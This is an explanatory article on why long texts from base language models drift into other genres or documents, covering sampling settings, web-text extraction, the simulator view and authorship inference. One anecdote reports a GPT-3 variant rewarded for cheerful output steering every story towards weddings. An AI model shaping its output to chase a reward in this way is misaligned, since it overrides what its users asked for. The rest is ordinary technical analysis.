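# Genre shifts and document boundaries in long texts generated by base language models

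## Long rollouts from base models and four ways they change

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of web pages, books, code and other writing. When a base model is given the opening of a short story and continues it for thousands of words, the text often stops being a short story. The prose may turn into a comment thread or a set of exam questions. The narrator may start to talk as the author, or the story may stop and be followed by an unrelated recipe.

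These changes might reveal how much probability a base model implicitly gives to each kind of document. Some kinds are far more common than others in the training data, and a model that predicts text well has to account for this somehow, although nobody writes the frequencies into it. If stories reliably turned into some other kind of document, that might reflect the probability the model gives to that kind, or it might reflect something else, such as how engineers prepared the training data. No large published study counts these changes in base models, and much of what researchers know comes from experiments with other aims or from models with further training.

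### From one token to a long text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text it computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. Take "She lit the lamp", and count each word as one token. The model's probability for the whole sentence is a product:

P(She lit the lamp) = P(She) × P(lit | She) × P(the | She lit) × P(lamp | She lit the)

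The bar means "given". *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) uses the same notation for the general rule, in which each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it.

To generate text from a base model, a program repeatedly draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back in. The result is called a rollout. G. and Lindsey (2026) point out in *From Simulation to Enaction* that a model in this first stage of training never encounters the consequences of its own outputs. In a long rollout, most of the model's input is text it generated earlier, and the program never removes a token.

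The program can also bend the probabilities before it draws. Temperature does this by dividing the model's raw scores by a constant, which sharpens the distribution when the constant is below 1 and flattens it when it is above 1. Truncated sampling throws unlikely tokens away. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the likeliest tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p; either way, the program rescales what remains so that it sums to 1. Suppose that after "She lit the" only four words were possible. With invented probabilities, and some rounding, the settings would work like this:

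| Next word | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| candle | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| fire | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.16 |
| fuse | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

Only the temperature 1 column, with no tokens cut off, shows the model's own probabilities. Small differences from those probabilities at each word can build up over a rollout. G. and Lindsey had the base version of Llama-3.1-70B continue twenty web texts at each of several temperatures and tracked its entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads probability across possible next tokens. At temperature 1 the entropy stayed roughly flat. At lower temperatures it fell as the text went on, and at a high temperature it rose. To use a rollout as evidence about a model's probabilities, a reader therefore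 has to know how the program drew the tokens.

A rollout can also stop, because base models learn to predict the end-of-text marker, a special token that developers place between documents in the training data. Generation software usually stops when the model produces this marker. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) ran three base models with a cap of 4,000 tokens and 100 rollouts for each of 100 prompts per task. On story prompts, 0.05% of rollouts from Qwen3-8B, 0.66% from Gemma-3-12B and 3.25% from Llama-3.1-8B reached the cap without a marker. The very long rollouts that people find strange are therefore a selected group, made up of the few that ran on without a marker and those where somebody set the software to continue past it.

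### Base models and post-trained models

Most people have only used models that went through a second stage of training, which *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls post-training. In this stage, developers use dialogues between a user and an assistant to adjust the model so that the assistant's replies are more helpful and accurate. A post-trained model responds to the text it is given, while a base model continues it.

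Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, built a corpus by having models continue the first 500 words of human texts from many genres. The base models needed only the raw text, but the chat models tended to analyse the passage, summarise it or answer questions about it unless a system prompt told them to continue it. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, had the same problem when they continued published short stories with a base version and three post-trained versions of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. They gave the base version the story so far and added instructions for the others to write only story text, without commentary.

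That instruction forbids some of the changes discussed here, and the base model was not given it. Comparing how often the two kinds of model leave the story would therefore partly measure the effect of the prompt.

Base models can be very good at matching the style of the document they are given, so a general inability to hold a style doesn't explain the changes. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compares generated English with human writing across genres, and the base version of Llama 3.1 was the closest match overall. Yet in long rollouts, base models shift to the style of a different document, often just as convincingly.

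### Four kinds of change

A *point-of-view switch* changes the perspective from which a story is told, for instance from one character to another or from "she" to "I", while the text stays inside the story. In a *frame shift*, a speaker outside the story takes over, as when the narrator gives way to the author discussing the draft. In a *genre shift*, the text becomes a different kind of document without an end-of-text marker in between. In a *boundary crossing*, the model emits an end-of-text marker and then begins another document.

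The following rollout is constructed. No model wrote it, and a real one would seldom fit all four changes into so little space.

> Ines had kept the light at Carrow Point for eleven years and knew every boat in the bay by its engine. On Thursday one of them did not come home. She lit the lamp early and stood at the glass, but could see nothing past the rocks.
>
> Tomas saw the light come on and thought, she's early. His hands were too cold to work the pump. He wondered whether she had found the spare battery he had left on the kitchen table.
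>
> I have rewritten that bit three times and I still don't like the battery. My grandfather really did keep a light, though he never lost anybody. Part two should be up on Sunday if work lets me.
>
> Questions 1 and 2 refer to the passage above.
> 1. Why does Ines light the lamp early? (2 marks)
> 2. What does the spare battery suggest about Tomas? (4 marks)
>
> (end-of-text marker)
>
> Grease a 20 cm tin and heat the oven to 180 degrees. Beat the butter and sugar until pale, then add the eggs one at a time.

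| Where it happens | Kind of change | Topic | Characters | Speaker | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tomas saw the light" | point-of-view switch | persists | persist | persists: the same narrator | persists |
| "I have rewritten that bit" | frame shift | persists, but the story is now a draft under discussion | no longer act | changes from narrator to author | persists: paragraphs of prose |
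| "Questions 1 and 2" | genre shift | persists | persist as names in questions | changes to an examiner | changes to numbered items with marks |
| the marker and the recipe | boundary crossing | changes | disappear | changes | changes |

The point-of-view switch is the weakest evidence of anything unusual, since novelists often do it, though a switch in the middle of a scene is odder than one at a chapter break. A new chapter also changes the scene without starting a new document. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* relays an anecdote about a version of GPT-3 that was no longer a base model. OpenAI had rewarded it for cheerful output, and it steered everything towards wedding parties. Once it did so by printing a row of asterisks, as a novelist might, and opening a new chapter at a wedding. The change was abrupt, but the text was still a story.

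The labels also depend on how finely one sorts documents. Stories on amateur fiction sites often have an author's note underneath, so a reader who knew from the start that the page came from such a site would see no break at "I have rewritten that bit". Similarly, a passage followed by questions can be a single exam paper. A reader who didn't know the source would change their idea of the document at these points. Whether the model's predictions change in a comparable way is a separate question.

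### Repetition loops and word salad

Long rollouts can also go wrong without becoming a new kind of document. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large a short news item about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. With beam search, a method that looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing at random, the model repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. They found that a phrase usually becomes more probable each time it recurs, which makes further repetition more likely. Drawing at random from the full distribution produced incoherent text about "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a professor called Chuperas Omwell, but it was still a news report, with Omwell talking to Sky News.

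Milička and colleagues saw a similar split across their corpus. At temperature 0, where the program always picks the most likely token, some models got stuck repeating themselves, while at temperature 1 models tended to drift from the topic, style or even language of the prompt. Their "drift" includes genre shifts but doesn't distinguish them from looser departures from the prompt. *Mind the Gap* (2025) also groups two failures together, reporting that base models asked to complete a story often produced repetitive text or something that was not a story. The remedy was to supply the opening lines of human stories.

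Truncation does not reliably stop a loop. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) reports that top-p sampling had little effect on how much models repeated themselves in natural text, though it varied what they repeated. Top-p may even help keep a loop going. In *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022), the researchers gave GPT-2 models prompts that already contained repetitions. GPT-2 Large kept repeating in 47% of cases under top-p, compared with 23% under a gentler rule that discards only tokens below a fixed probability. The researchers hypothesized that once the model gives the loop's next word a high enough probability, top-p discards every other word.

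Averages can fail to show which failure has occurred. Li and colleagues sampled a base model's continuations of *New Yorker* stories at temperature 1.2 and top-p 0.95. The continuations averaged 498 words in 12 sentences, or about 41 words per sentence, while the human endings averaged 875 words in 56 sentences, or about 16 words per sentence. The sentence count depends on full stops and capital letters, so the base model's figure would fit either word salad or a shift into lists or some other layout with few full stops. One would have to read the texts to tell which occurred.

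Some cases are borderline. In a GPT-3 sample that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, the text becomes the word "and" repeated on line after line, followed by "This essay discusses how to use GPT-2". The explanation given there is that GPT-3's training text included discussions of GPT-2 that quoted its loops, so an essay about GPT-2 could reasonably be expected after a loop. By the definitions above, the repeated "and" is a loop and the essay is a genre shift.

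### Document type as an unknown

Bayes' rule is the standard way to infer something unobserved, here the document type, from evidence. The *prior* is the probability of each type before any text has appeared. The *posterior* is the probability of each type given the text so far. Multiplying each type's prior by the probability of the text given that type, then rescaling the results to add up to 1, gives the posterior.

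Suppose, with invented numbers, that the text so far is the first two paragraphs about Ines and Tomas, and that 90% of documents that begin this way are stories and 10% are exam papers. Then the line "Questions 1 and 2 refer to the passage above" appears. A line like this comes at this point in one exam paper in ten and one story in ten thousand. Multiplying each share by the probability of the line gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for the exam paper and 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.00009 for the story, so the posterior for "exam paper" is about 99%. More paragraphs about the lighthouse would not change the odds if they were equally probable in both types of document.

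A base model outputs probabilities for tokens, and an observer has to infer any prior over document types from them. The model itself does not necessarily compute the sum.

Marks and colleagues compare a base model to an author who has to keep track of the characters' minds. In a story that a base version of Claude continued, Linda wants a job reference from David, who is secretly after the same job. To continue it well, a model needs some grasp of what each of them believes and wants. But a simulated character lasts only as long as the text supports it. Ines has thoughts while the likely next words are about what she thinks. In the exam questions she is just a name in a two-mark question, and in the recipe she doesn't appear at all, even if the earlier paragraphs are still in the model's input. Marks and colleagues regard the assistant in a chat product as a similar kind of character, refined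 by post-training.

Genre shifts in long rollouts have four main possible explanations. The model may be copying pages that change partway, since many web pages have a story followed by readers' comments. It may be inferring the type of document from the text so far and switching when another type becomes more likely. Sampling may produce an improbable token that makes the text odd, and the most likely continuation of odd text may belong to another genre. Or the shifts may come from how engineers prepare the training data, cutting documents up and joining the pieces into sequences of fixed length. More than one of these could contribute to the same rollout.

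## The view that the model copies pages that change partway through

The simplest of the four explanations is that the model is working as it should, since many real documents also change partway through. News articles run on into readers' comments, chapters of fan fiction end with a note from the author, forum stories have replies underneath, and some novels change narrator with every chapter. Training pushes a base model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its data, so a model that predicts well should move from story to comments about as often as its training pages did. The model copies the way one kind of text follows another, though the words can be entirely new.

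A change can be rare at any given token and still be likely in a long rollout. The *hazard* is the probability that a change happens at the next token, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose the hazard for stories is a constant 1 in 5,000, an invented figure. The probability of a change within n tokens is then

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)ⁿ

which comes to about 10% for 500 tokens and 55% for 4,000. Somebody used to short samples would think the model held a story well, and would then be surprised by the long ones, although the hazard never changed.

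Few web pages are that long. Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, measured thirteen public training corpora. The median document had 244 tokens in C4, 388 in FineWeb and 614 in DCLM, all collections of web text, compared with 77,297 in Dolma's books. Some web pages probably reach thousands of tokens because of comments. YourText.Guru's *Multilingual main content extraction*, a company blog post, reports that user comments made up nearly half the characters labelled as main content in the Dragnet benchmark. If long pages are more often mixed, people who look only at very long rollouts are seeing the kind of text most likely to change.

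### What text extraction leaves in

Whether these mixtures end up in a model's training data depends on the extractor, the program developers use to pull text out of a web page's HTML and select which parts of the page to keep as content.

The builders of C4 started from plain text supplied by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and filtered it line by line. As *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) sets out, they kept a line only if it had at least three words and ended in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. They also threw away any page with fewer than five sentences. None of their rules concerns comments, so a comment stays or goes by its length and punctuation. On an invented story page, the line rule would work like this:

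| Line on the page | Result |
|---|---|
| The Keeper of Carrow Point | dropped: no final punctuation |
| On Thursday one of them did not come home. | kept |
| Part two should be up on Sunday if work lets me. | kept |
| 14 comments | dropped: two words, no final punctuation |
| seabird77, 3 March | dropped: no final punctuation |
| Who took the spare battery? | kept |
| please update soon | dropped: no final punctuation |

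In the remaining text, a narrator, an author and a reader speak in three consecutive lines, with nothing to show that the speaker has changed. A model that copied such pages faithfully would also change speakers without marking it. An abrupt frame shift is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost track of its document.

Freeburg writes that C4's rule discards every heading. That is nearly right, but "CHAPTER 1. Loomings." from *Moby-Dick* has three words and a full stop, so it would pass. The rule is also unusually severe. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that it removed around 30% of all tokens. FineWeb omits the rule for that reason, although it improved the score on the test benchmark more than any other single C4 rule.

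Most later corpora used an extractor that works on the HTML itself. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compares three common ones. JusText splits a page into blocks and classifies each by its length, share of links and number of common words. Trafilatura also uses rules, but its developer designed it to capture lists, tables and comments as well as full sentences. Resiliparse applies simpler rules to HTML tags and is much faster. The Pile and Nemotron-CC used jusText for their web text, FineWeb used trafilatura, and DCLM used resiliparse.

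| Method | Tends to keep | Tends to drop | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4's line rule | punctuated sentences | headings, names, dates, menu items | kept if punctuated and at least three words long |
| jusText | blocks of full sentences | tables, link-heavy blocks | depends on the length and wording of each block |
| trafilatura | prose, lists, tables | most boilerplate | kept unless the user turns them off |
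| resiliparse (main-content mode) | prose, section titles, dates, tables | navigation, sidebars, footers | kept if the user turns the option on |

The corpus papers broadly agree on how strict the tools are. *The Pile* (2021) chose jusText after inspecting its output, and found that trafilatura preserved page structure better but kept too much boilerplate, such as menus and notices. *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper behind DCLM, compared extractors on about 900,000 pages and found that resiliparse kept roughly 10% more text than trafilatura, some of it section titles and dates. Common Crawl's own plain text was at least twice as long as either. In *WCXB* (2026), a benchmark for extractors, resiliparse recovered 74.5% of the passages it should have kept, against 69.5% for trafilatura, but it also let through 22.8% of the passages it should have removed. A model could learn from leftover text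 like this that stories end in lists of related posts.

It is harder to establish whether FineWeb and DCLM kept comments. According to Trafilatura's *Python usage* page, the tool includes comments by default, but a single setting can exclude them, so the default alone doesn't show that FineWeb contains them. The manual for Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* describes a main-content mode, which Li, Gardner and colleagues say DCLM used. A separate setting makes the tool treat comment sections as main content, but Resiliparse's reference page lists its default as "None" without explaining whether that keeps or removes comments.

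The choice of extractor also affects which pages survive filtering. Li, Gardner and colleagues ran all three extractors on the same crawl and then applied the same filters to each output. Only 39% of the surviving pages did so under more than one extractor. Among websites with at least 50 surviving pages, about a quarter got 60% or more of them from a single extractor. Two base models whose developers both describe the training data as filtered web text may therefore have seen very different numbers of stories with comments. This is a problem for the copying view as it stands, because its proponents can explain almost any shift by assuming that the right pages were in the data, and outsiders can rarely check.

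### Answers and programs that run on

Engineers have seen the same behaviour in tasks much shorter than a story. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes Codex, a model that OpenAI trained on Python code from GitHub. To test it, Chen, Tworek and colleagues gave it the start of one function and used stop sequences to end generation as soon as it began something new at the left margin, such as another function, a class or a comment. Without the stop sequences, Codex would have kept writing code. Most Python files contain more than one function, so more code was a good prediction of how the file would continue, but the test needed only one function.

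In its model card for Phi-2, a small base model from 2023, Microsoft warns that the model often adds irrelevant or extra text after its first answer. Microsoft attributes this to training data made up mainly of textbooks, where an answer is often followed by the next exercise. This applies the copying explanation to a particular model, but it is only plausible, because Microsoft doesn't compare Phi-2 in the card with a similar model trained on fewer textbooks.

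### Experiments with chapter headings

Freeburg's experiments come closest to testing whether base models have learnt how documents divide into parts. They concern chapter headings and similar lines, which Freeburg calls announcements. Freeburg prepared 21 books of narrative or sustained argument in up to three versions. One had Markdown headings, such as "## CHAPTER IV", another had the same words on a bare line, and the third had no headings. Freeburg made the third version only for the twelve books whose headings were plain labels, since deleting a descriptive title would also remove information about the story. Freeburg then measured how well five base models, with between 0.6 and 8.2 billion parameters, predicted identical passages of ordinary prose after each version.

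All five models predicted the prose less well when the heading was missing, by 0.22 to 0.58 thousandths of a nat per byte, where a nat is a unit of surprise based on the natural logarithm. At the top of that range, a 1,500-byte passage becomes about 0.42 times as probable as it was with the heading. When one of the models read the whole of *Moby-Dick*, its predictions worsened most over the first 16 tokens after a deleted heading, and the effect had vanished by about 1,000 tokens.

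Replacing Markdown headings with bare lines made no detectable difference to how much the models gained from distant context. Freeburg later added a sixth model, which gave the same results for deletion and distant context but predicted slightly better overall with bare headings. On the whole, the presence of the line helps a model, and the symbols in front of it matter little.

These results show that base models learn what tends to come after a heading, as the copying view requires. But the results don't distinguish that view from others, because a model that inferred the type of document would also use headings.

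Freeburg also gave four of the models up to 7,936 tokens of a book to continue, and scored the first 1,500 bytes of each continuation. At 31 places, the book's next line was originally a chapter heading. Freeburg removed that heading and all earlier ones from the text to test whether the models would insert one.

The models almost never added headings. At temperature 0, three models added none at any of the 31 places, and the smallest added one, in the middle of a repetition loop. A repetition test flagged between 84% and 100% of the continuations in every condition, so most of this text was useless as evidence. Freeburg therefore ran the two smallest models again at temperature 1, where the looping disappeared and the paragraphs were about as long as the original writers' paragraphs. One model added no headings, and the other's only apparent heading was a numbered endnote in a continuation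 of Matthew Arnold.

The null result fits the copying view. A book that still has no headings after thousands of tokens probably has none later, so a model that continues it faithfully should not add any. The result also counts against the idea that base models impose a web page's layout on any text they are given, at least for headings in long literary texts.

It shows much less about comments and author's notes. Freeburg's detector looks for headings, list markers and other short lines that stand apart from the prose, so it would miss an author's note written in full sentences. The books were public-domain literature, which seldom comes with replies from readers. The sample was also small, with 31 continuations of 1,500 bytes each, or roughly 8,000 words. If a model's text turned into something else once every 10,000 words on average, a sample of that size would show no change almost half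 the time.

### How closely generated text matches its source

If models copy pages faithfully, their text should also have the same range of styles as the pages. Ju, Blix and Williams (2025) tested this for sentence structure in *Domain Regeneration*. They gave models the openings of Wikipedia articles and news stories, or just the titles of threads from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and had the models write the rest at temperature 1. They compared the results with the human originals on five measures, including reading difficulty and the depth of each sentence's grammatical tree.

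On most measures the generated text varied less than the human text and had fewer extreme cases. The human news stories, for example, had an average reading difficulty of US school grade 12.6, with a standard deviation of 8.2. Llama 2's versions averaged 12.7, with a standard deviation of only 2.1. The averages for the three sources did not converge, and on several measures they moved further apart, with the forum answers becoming simpler than the originals and the Wikipedia articles more complex.

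This narrowing could affect genre shifts because pages that change partway through may be among the extreme cases. A model that reproduced typical news stories but lost the unusual ones would change genre less often than its training pages do, so copying alone would predict too many shifts. But the narrowing may have come from how Ju and colleagues ran their study, since they mostly used models that had been through instruction tuning, a form of post-training, and their prompts named the kind of text to write. In the benchmark described earlier, the base version of Llama 3.1 matched human style most closely, which suggests that base models keep more of the range.

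### Point-of-view switches

The copying view makes a more definite prediction about point-of-view switches. They should usually come at a chapter or scene break, because novelists who alternate between narrators usually switch there. In Freeburg's narrative books, a chapter or section boundary came every 3,078 tokens on average, so a 4,000-token rollout that copied such books would usually reach at least one. If the narrator changed from Ines to Tomas at that boundary, and the new narrator was consistent afterward, copying would be enough to explain the switch.

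A switch from "she" to "I" in the middle of a paragraph is harder to explain as copying. Suppose a rollout has "She climbed the stairs and I could not find the matches", where both pronouns refer to Ines, the only person in the lighthouse. Published fiction has few examples of this. Some novels move between several characters' thoughts within a scene, but they normally stay in the third person. Amateur writers do make this switch by mistake, so training data contains some examples. Copying could therefore explain an occasional slip, but not why a model would slip more often than amateur writers do.

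Switches at an ordinary paragraph break, like the one from Ines to Tomas in the constructed rollout earlier, fall between these two cases. Extraction can produce them, even though they look like errors. If a novel on a website used the narrator's name as the title of each chapter, C4's line rule would delete "Ines" and "Tomas" and the chapters would run together. The rule would also delete a row of asterisks between scenes. A model trained on the resulting text could learn to change narrators without warning. Because the rule removes whole lines, it would rarely cause a switch within a paragraph, except on pages with a line break every few words.

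To use this as evidence, someone would have to record where each switch falls and compare the pattern with the one in human fiction processed by the same extractor.

### The missing comparison

The same approach would work for genre shifts and frame shifts. A researcher could take stories from web pages that were not in the training data, prepare them with the same extractor, and cut each one after, say, 500 tokens. The model would continue each opening at temperature 1 with no truncation. Both the real page and the rollout would stop at the end-of-text marker, and readers who didn't know which was which would mark any change of genre or speaker. If the model is copying, the rollouts should change about as often as the real pages, at similar distances from the start, and into the same kinds of text.

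Detecting a difference between the model and real pages would take a fairly large sample. Suppose 2% of the real pages change within the next 2,000 tokens. A researcher would need about 1,140 pages and as many rollouts to have an 80% chance of detecting a model that changes twice as often, at the usual 5% significance level. The experiment would not be expensive by the field's standards, but nobody appears to have published one.

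If generated texts changed genre partway through much more often than real pages do, something besides copying would be causing some of the shifts, such as errors that build up during sampling. Matching rates would be harder to interpret, because a model that accurately inferred the document type would also produce them.

Changing the training data would test more directly whether mixed pages cause the shifts. Li, Gardner and colleagues have already trained models on versions of one crawl produced with different text extractors, and compared the models on standard benchmarks and on tasks with tables and code. A similar experiment could train two models on the same pages, with the comments removed for only one. If the copying view is right, the model trained with the comments should turn stories into comment threads more often.

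## The view that the model infers what kind of document it is in

Copying explains less when a rollout changes in a way that few real pages do. A second explanation is that the model infers the type of document from the text so far. Its input usually has no label identifying it as a historical novel, a parody or an exam paper, but the best prediction of the next token depends on which of these it is, so a model has to infer the type to predict well. When something appears that fits another type better, the model's predictions change, and so does the rest of the rollout.

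### Simulators and simulacra

Janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI alignment company Conjecture, set out the best-known version of this view in 2022. Janus called a base model a *simulator* and the characters and other things in its text *simulacra*, and compared the two to the laws of physics and the objects that obey them. Janus argued that the beliefs and aims of a character in generated text belong to the character and not to the model, just as the ignorance of a student who fails an exam belongs to the student and not to the laws of physics.

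On this account, the model is a rule for how text develops. The ideal rule gives each continuation a probability equal to the frequency it would have among all the documents that could have started this way. A page or two of text leaves open many possibilities about who wrote it and why, and the rule keeps all of them, weighted by how well each fits the text.

Some people describe GPT-3 as an agent that wants to play roles. Janus objected that such an agent might steer text towards whatever is easy to predict, and that training doesn't reward a base model for doing this, because developers don't sample its output during training and judge the consequences. Training doesn't reward the model for protecting a story from interruption either.

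### The virtual author

Fictional characters act for their own reasons and also because a writer needs them to. An ambitious villain overlooks something obvious because the plot requires a downfall. Janus therefore suggested that each character has a *virtual author*, whose intentions can be quite different from the character's. To continue the story about Ines, a model has to predict both what a lighthouse keeper would do and what this kind of writer would have the character do.

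Besides narrating, writers apologise for late chapters, explain their choices and argue with readers. A frame shift therefore doesn't require a new virtual author, since the same one can stop writing as the narrator, Ines, and start writing about her.

If this view is right, frame shifts should be more likely after signs that the writer is an amateur, such as a character whose name changes halfway through, because amateurs often publish on sites where they talk to their readers. The text after the shift should also suit the apparent writer. For example, a polished imitation of Dickens should shift into a preface or an editor's footnote more often than into a note about when part two will be posted. No one appears to have measured either pattern.

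Some informal evidence suggests that the virtual author can change. In *impressions from base gpt 4*, a set of notes on early sessions with the base version of GPT-4, Janus reports that the model imitated Janus's voice well. But when Janus stopped choosing the continuations that sounded right, the voice drifted, and on some branches it began to resemble continental philosophy. This may have happened because the text never fully established who was writing, or just because the imitation was imperfect.

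### The mixture formula and the Victorian phone

The account has a simple mathematical form:

P(next token | text) = Σ P(type | text) × P(next token | type, text)

The sum runs over all document types. The first factor is the posterior probability of a type, and the second is the probability the token would have if the document were certainly of that type. A model that follows this formula averages the predictions for all types, giving the most weight to those that fit the text best, so it doesn't have to settle on one type.

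Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gives an example from Janus's work with GPT-3 in which the model is writing a story set in the Victorian era and a character takes out her cell phone. According to Janus, mistakes like this are the most common way to get stories whose characters discuss the inconsistencies in their world and wonder whether it is a dream or a simulation. Alexander argues that the model predicts the next part as if a human had written the text, and a human who put a phone in a Victorian story probably had a reason.

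Invented numbers show how one object could have such a large effect. The probabilities just before the phone appears serve as the priors for this step:

| Document type | Probability before the phone | Probability of a phone here | Product | Probability after the phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical novel | 0.98 | 0.000001 | 0.00000098 | 0.05 |
| Dream or time-slip fiction | 0.018 | 0.001 | 0.000018 | 0.86 |
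| Parody | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.000002 | 0.10 |

The last column is each product divided by the sum of all three, rounded. Even in dream fiction, a phone has a probability of only one in a thousand at this point. But it is a thousand times less likely in a historical novel, and the posterior depends on that ratio.

The change affects the probabilities of later words. Suppose "dream" has a 0.0001 probability of being the next token in a historical novel, 0.01 in dream fiction and 0.002 in a parody. Before the phone appears, the formula gives "dream" a probability of about 0.0003. Afterwards it gives about 0.009, roughly thirty times as much. If the program draws "dream", dream fiction becomes even more probable.

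### Whether training produces this kind of inference

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, use the same formula with artificial languages in place of document types. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on sequences that each came from a newly generated artificial language, so the model could predict well only by inferring the language from the sequence. They then gave it Wikipedia text in six human languages absent from its training data. With no change to its weights, its error fell from 8 bits per byte, the rate for uniform guessing, to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte after a million bytes.

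An ordinary base model can memorise a great deal, so it might rely less on inference, but Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that some inference is unavoidable whenever the training text comes from several separate sources. In one of their toy examples, one source is about Harry Potter and the other is about Willy Wonka, and a model has to use earlier tokens to tell which it has been given. They also trained small transformers on artificial sources and found that the error at each position converged on the value their theory gives for an ideal predictor.

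In that toy example, however, a sequence that starts in one source stays there, so a model that had learnt the two sources perfectly would never move from Hogwarts to the chocolate factory. Inferring the source therefore does not cause genre shifts by itself, and a perfect model would change genre no more often than real documents do. In the table above, about 95% of the phone's total probability comes from dream fiction and parody. If a perfect model generated a phone in a Victorian parlour, the story would usually have been a dream or a parody from the start.

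The simulator account can explain further shifts only if the text contains something that should not be there. A person may have typed it in, or the model may have produced it by mistake. The sampling-error view starts from the second possibility.

### The loop that became an essay

The same reasoning applies to the GPT-3 sample mentioned earlier, in which a loop of the word "and" led to an essay about GPT-2. Alexander reports that GPT-3 also sometimes followed a loop with a sentence identifying the text as the output of a language model.

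Suppose, again with invented figures, that one web page in 1,000 discusses language models and that one in 50 of those quotes a loop, while only one in 100,000 other pages contains one. Seeing a loop then raises the probability that the page is about language models from 0.1% to about 67%. An essay on GPT-2 is therefore a reasonable guess, and in this case it was close to the truth.

But the text before the loop also hinted at AI. Janus was using GPT-3 to generate documentation for a piece of writing software, and that text already mentioned interactions with "the AI". A model could have moved from that mention to the topic of GPT-2 without using the repeated word as evidence. A better test would put the same loop into a story unrelated to AI, such as one about a lighthouse, and compare base models trained only on text from before GPT-2's release in 2019 with models also trained on later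 text. If the account is right, only the later models should switch to essays about GPT-2.

### Samples selected by hand

People who were looking for striking text found both of these examples. Janus often wrote with Loom, a tool that arranges continuations in a branching tree and lets the user choose which to extend. Alexander's longest sample is Harry Potter fan fiction in which a professor describes magical books with self-aware inhabitants, and it reads like GPT-3 describing itself. Alexander admits it is a "rigged demo". Janus picked a favourite after exploring many branches, and Alexander quoted the best parts.

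Selection of this kind can make rare events look normal. In the GPT-4 sessions, Janus generated four continuations of 100 tokens at a time. If a character asked whether the world is real in 1% of such continuations, a single rollout of twenty steps would contain the question about 18% of the time. Somebody who generated four continuations at each step would see it about 55% of the time, and if they selected it, the rest of the text would build on it.

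Selected samples show that a model can move from a phone to a dream, but not how often it does so or how often the same phone leads to something else. The frequency of other outcomes matters more here, because the simulator account predicts that dreams should be more common than most alternatives.

Chakrabarti (2023), in *Situational awareness example*, describes attempts to produce these moments, mostly with code-davinci-002, an OpenAI base model. Characters in many kinds of text would remark on accumulated inconsistencies and ask whether they were in a simulation, but this was not always easy to bring about deliberately. Chakrabarti did not consider the results conclusive, and also points out that the training data contains many stories and essays about simulations. A conversation might therefore turn to that subject without any anomaly prompting it.

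One of these sessions came close to a genre shift. The prompt was a dialogue in which two characters from Stanisław Lem's fiction agree that they are simulated. In one continuation, the dialogue carried on, but capitalised headings and bullet points began to divide it, and the characters' escape plan turned into something like the instructions for a game. The prompt contained no obvious mistake to explain the change.

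### Guessing who wrote a text

Research on authorship offers better-controlled evidence. The author, like the document type, is a fact about a text's origin that the text may not state. *Truesight*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that base models learn to infer the author because who wrote a text strongly affects which words come next. It also warns that most of the evidence is anecdotal. A model that seems to recognise a style may be relying on the topic, names in the text or memorised passages.

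Token probabilities differ detectably between authors. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025), Stropkay, Chen and colleagues trained separate GPT-2 models from scratch on the works of eight authors. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author more accurately than text by the others. Slight differences compound over a passage. If each token is on average 1% more probable under one author than another, a 500-token passage is about 145 times as probable.

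An informal test suggests that base models can use this. Before publishing a new post, the blogger dynomight asked ten chat models who had written it. Two answered correctly, and five of the others guessed Scott Alexander. A commenter then pasted the post into the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, added "Author:", and got "dynomiiiiiiiiiight". The extra letters appeared again when the commenter resampled.

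The odd spelling probably came from the blog itself, which once used it in a subscription form. If so, the model had learnt what used to appear on the site. It still had to connect a new post with the site, but it could have done so by topic as well as by style. Another commenter objected that a single answer from each chat model is very little data.

Janus's notes on GPT-4 describe errors that look like the effect of a prior. When the model had only a little of Janus's writing, its errors tended toward a more stereotypical person, such as one with a more traditional background. These errors largely disappeared with more text, as they should if the model was updating a prior, although Janus did not measure the change.

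Formal experiments give similar evidence. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes work by Hu and colleagues, who used pretrained models such as Llama-3-70B to estimate how well a disputed text fits each candidate author's writing. With ten candidates and one sample from each, accuracy was about 85% on film reviews and blogs, compared with 10% for random guessing. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) also uses the probabilities that models give to text. Its method was substantially better at deciding whether texts share an author than prompting models of similar size for an answer. This suggests that a model's probabilities can contain information about the author that is missing from its answers.

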